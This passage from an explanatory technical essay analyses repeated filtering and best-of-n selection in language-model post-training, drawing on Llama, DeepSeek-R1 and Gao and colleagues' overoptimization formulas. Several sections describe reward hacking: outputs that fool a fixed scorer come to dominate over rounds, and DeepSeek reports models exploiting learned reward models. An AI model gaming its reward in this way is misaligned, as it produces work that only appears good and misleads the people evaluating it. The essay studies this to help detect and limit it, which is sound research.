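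| Pipeline | Selection | Scorer | KL divergence per round (nats) | Threshold by mean cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Best of 10 to 100 (range discussed) | Reward model | 1.4 to 3.6 | Top 18% to top 2% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Best of 10 to 30, before the extra filter | Reward model | 1.4 to 2.4 | Top 18% to top 6.5% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | All correct solutions | Answer check | Depends on success rate | – |
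| *From Clicks to Preference* | Top 3 of 50 | Reward model | 2.3 | Top 7.8% |
| *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* | Score of at least 0.5 | Image score | 0.56 | Top 57% |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | Correct answers among 4 | Answer check and agreement | Depends on success rate | – |

Even if the fine-tuned model copies the selected outputs exactly, as the figures assume, one round of any of the reward-model pipelines is mild compared with best-of-400, where the GSM8K verifier peaked. With a decent scorer, theory and experiment both predict that selection this mild will help. It does help in practice, but this is an easy test to pass.

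### Whether the copy keeps the gain

Meta's researchers plotted the highest and the median reward in pools of up to 100 answers, and described the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best. The gain is only potential because the fine-tuned model typically sees a few top-scoring answers for each prompt and has to generalize to new prompts. It may learn what made those answers better, or whatever they most visibly share, such as length or layout. In early rounds of Llama 3, the developers found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in their mostly model-generated data, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. The reward model may have scored answers with these habits higher, or the language model may already have had them.

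Filtering helped little in the image experiment. Fine-tuning on the 57.1% of samples that passed did no better than the baseline on three benchmarks and on the text category of a fourth. Reward-weighted regression, which gives samples with higher rewards more weight in training, did better on every reported measure. The paper suggests that the gains come from how training applies the reward and not from filtering alone. The difference may simply reflect the threshold, which selects slightly less strongly than best-of-4 and gives a barely passing image the same weight as an excellent one.

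Some methods copy best-of-n sampling more exactly. BOND, for instance, trains the model to match the best-of-n distribution itself. This should bring the model's gold reward closer to that of best-of-n sampling, but it won't always raise it. When n is past the point where gold reward peaks, an exact copy shows the same decline. A less exact copy that selects less strongly may then get a higher gold reward, just as a model that misses its requested label can. Tests of such methods therefore need to measure both proxy and gold reward at several values of n.

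*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) explains why developers copy best-of-n more often than exact tilting. Rejection sampling can produce exact tilting if it accepts an output with reward r with probability

exp[(r − r_max) / β]

where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, an output that scores 0.5 has a 1 in 22,000 chance of acceptance, so most of the computing is wasted. Best-of-n always accepts a fixed share. The paper proves that such rules still solve the KL-penalised problem, only with a reshaped reward in place of the original one (for best-of-n, a reward based on rank).

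### What repetition does under a fixed scorer

Filtering repeatedly with the same scorer compounds the selection, as repeated labelling does in Quark. If the model matches the distribution of the kept samples exactly after each round, k rounds of keeping the top fraction q select the top qᵏ of the original distribution, and the KL divergence from the original is k × log(1/q). Five rounds of keeping the top 10% select the top 1 in 100,000, with a KL divergence of 11.5 nats.

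Best-of-n compounds in the same way. The winner's percentile is below u with probability uⁿ, and a second round raises this to the power n, so k rounds of best-of-n are exactly best-of-nᵏ. Six rounds at Llama 3's pool sizes of 10 to 30 would be between best-of-1,000,000 and best-of-729,000,000, or 12.8 to 19.4 nats, if Meta had kept one scorer and each new model had perfectly copied the distribution of the previous round's winners. Neither condition held, so these numbers are far above the real selection strength, but they show that the size of each pool is a poor measure of selection across a whole pipeline.

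Repeated filtering also takes fewer draws to reach extreme selection. Finding a top 1 in 100,000 output directly takes about 100,000 draws. Five rounds, each keeping the top 10%, take about ten draws per kept output in each round, or fifty in all.

The next table shows the gold reward after repeated filtering, calculated with the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, for two illustrative ratios of the formula's coefficients. The last two columns give the gain over the base policy as a share of the peak gain.

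| Rounds of top 10% | Share of the original distribution | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, α/β = 3 | Gain, α/β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.3 | 100% | 94% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6 | 81% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 43% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.2 | −5% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 11.5 | −59% | 51% |

With the weaker scorer, one round is ideal and the fourth leaves the model slightly worse than it was at the start. (The fifth row lies beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues tested.)

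All this applies when the threshold rises with the model's scores. With a fixed threshold, filtering again changes nothing once every output passes, so it is harmless to repeat an exact correctness filter or an exact request for five stars. Repeatedly asking for the best tenth of the latest outputs is not harmless. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks favoured this moving percentile and hoped that bad new behaviour would take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice it.

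The arithmetic gives Marks's hope a little support. If each round keeps only the top-scoring 10% of outputs, a trick that fools the scorer completely becomes ten times as common each round. A trick that starts in one output in a million is still in only one in 1,000 after three rounds, which a spot check could easily miss, but it is in every output after six. Marks also suggested drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human examples. If the model copies its training data exactly, the trick then grows about fivefold per round, reaches 1.8% of outputs after six rounds and can never exceed about half. That gives more warning, though the ceiling is rather high.

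### Renewing the scorer

Pipelines with several rounds usually collect new human judgements along the way. Suppose each round keeps the top-scoring 10% of outputs, and the first reward model mistakenly gives top scores to a type of bad output that makes up 1 in 1,000 of what it sees. If the same model scores every round, these bad outputs make up 1% of the selected outputs after one round, 10% after two and all of them after three. If each round instead uses a new reward model that scores the old type correctly but makes a different, equally common mistake, bad outputs stay at 1% after each round.

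This protection covers the reward model's mistakes but not the raters'. If raters always overlook a fault, every reward model trained on their judgements will miss it too. The scorer is therefore effectively fixed for that fault, and the qᵏ arithmetic applies in full.

Updating the reward model also helps because a reward model becomes less useful as the answers improve. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs from its own test set when the annotators saw a large difference between the answers, but on only 54.7% when they saw almost none. After several rounds of selection, the candidate answers are more alike, so more of the comparisons are difficult.

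Gao and colleagues derived a formula for renewal in reinforcement learning. Take their curve for a single reward model, split the distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) into k equal steps with a new reward model for each, and add up the gains:

R = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Renewal therefore adds β × d × log k, so going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four. The α term doesn't change, so renewal doesn't reduce regressional Goodhart.

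The formula requires α and β to stay the same in every round and the distances d to add up. Under these assumptions, using k reward models multiplies the highest achievable gold reward by k, and that growth can't continue for long. Gao and colleagues expected the result to hold only up to some number of rounds and to fail when the steps became too short, and they left testing it to later work.

Repeated filtering violates both assumptions. The KL divergences of the rounds add up, and d is the square root of their total, so five rounds of keeping the top 10% give a d of 3.4 rather than the 7.6 that adding the distances would give. Each round also leaves less variety to select from. With a perfect scorer and normally distributed quality, the first round raises mean quality by 1.75 standard deviations and the second by only 0.91, because the spread has shrunk to 0.41 of its original size. In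 practice, developers can restore some variety by sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. Meta's researchers found that the best temperature changed during training and was 1.2 to 1.3 for a later Llama 2 model. But a higher temperature also changes the base policy, so the next round starts from a distribution that contains more odd outputs.

The formula is thus a better guide to reinforcement learning than to filtering. But Russo shows that if the developer collects fresh outputs after every training step, filtering on success becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, apart from the step size. He warns that progress over many rounds may stall if the model collapses onto a poor policy, since nothing forces it to explore.

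A later experiment shows that updating the reward model can come too late to reverse overoptimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tracks gold score and KL divergence through several iterations, with different choices of preference data, reward model and starting policy. Some runs overoptimized so strongly that the methods for choosing the next starting policy couldn't recover them. This is a reason to fine-tune from a clean model in each round instead of continuing from the last one. Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and the embodied model all returned to a pre-trained checkpoint for this stage. Doing so protects the new model only partly, because the training data still come from the later model and carry its faults.

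### The declines that developers have reported

Product developers rarely have a reason to keep selecting once quality drops, so their papers seldom include the part of the curve where it declines. The few regressions they do describe have several causes.

The third version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained it only on samples from the second version, and suspected that forgetting was the cause. A skill that appears in few of the highest-scoring samples can fade even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

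To filter code training data for Llama 3, Meta had an earlier Llama model grade correctness and style, and kept only examples with full marks on both. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because applying the same strict cut-off to every prompt had removed too many of the hard problems. Meta fixed this by rewriting some of the hardest answers until they passed. On a plot, the drop would look just like overoptimization, since performance fell as selection tightened, but the answers that survived the filter may well have been better than those it removed.

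The largest Llama 3 model did not improve when trained on code it had generated itself, and sometimes got worse, while smaller models improved a lot on data from a larger one. Running the code did help the largest model. Meta generated about a million programming dialogues, tested the solutions, and had the model revise those that failed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. The tests provided information that the model's own judgement lacked, so this result supports filtering by a better measure more than filtering more strictly.

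DeepSeek published the clearest Goodhart curve of the group, but it comes from reinforcement learning. As DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. It then used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. The curve is imperfect evidence of Goodhart's law, since the reward model was trained to judge helpfulness on non-reasoning questions, and programming skill could fall while helpfulness improved.

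Final benchmark scores don't show the effect of filtering alone either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of problems on the AIME 2024 math competition, and the earlier DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.2%, but R1 also went through one stage of reinforcement learning before the training on filtered data and another after it. To find where quality peaks, a developer would have to freeze the scorer, keep filtering after quality started to drop, and have people judge the model from every round. In 2022, Marks proposed nearly this experiment, which would repeat Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries with a frozen reward model and a model that keeps training on its own high-percentile outputs, to see how quickly the summaries get worse.
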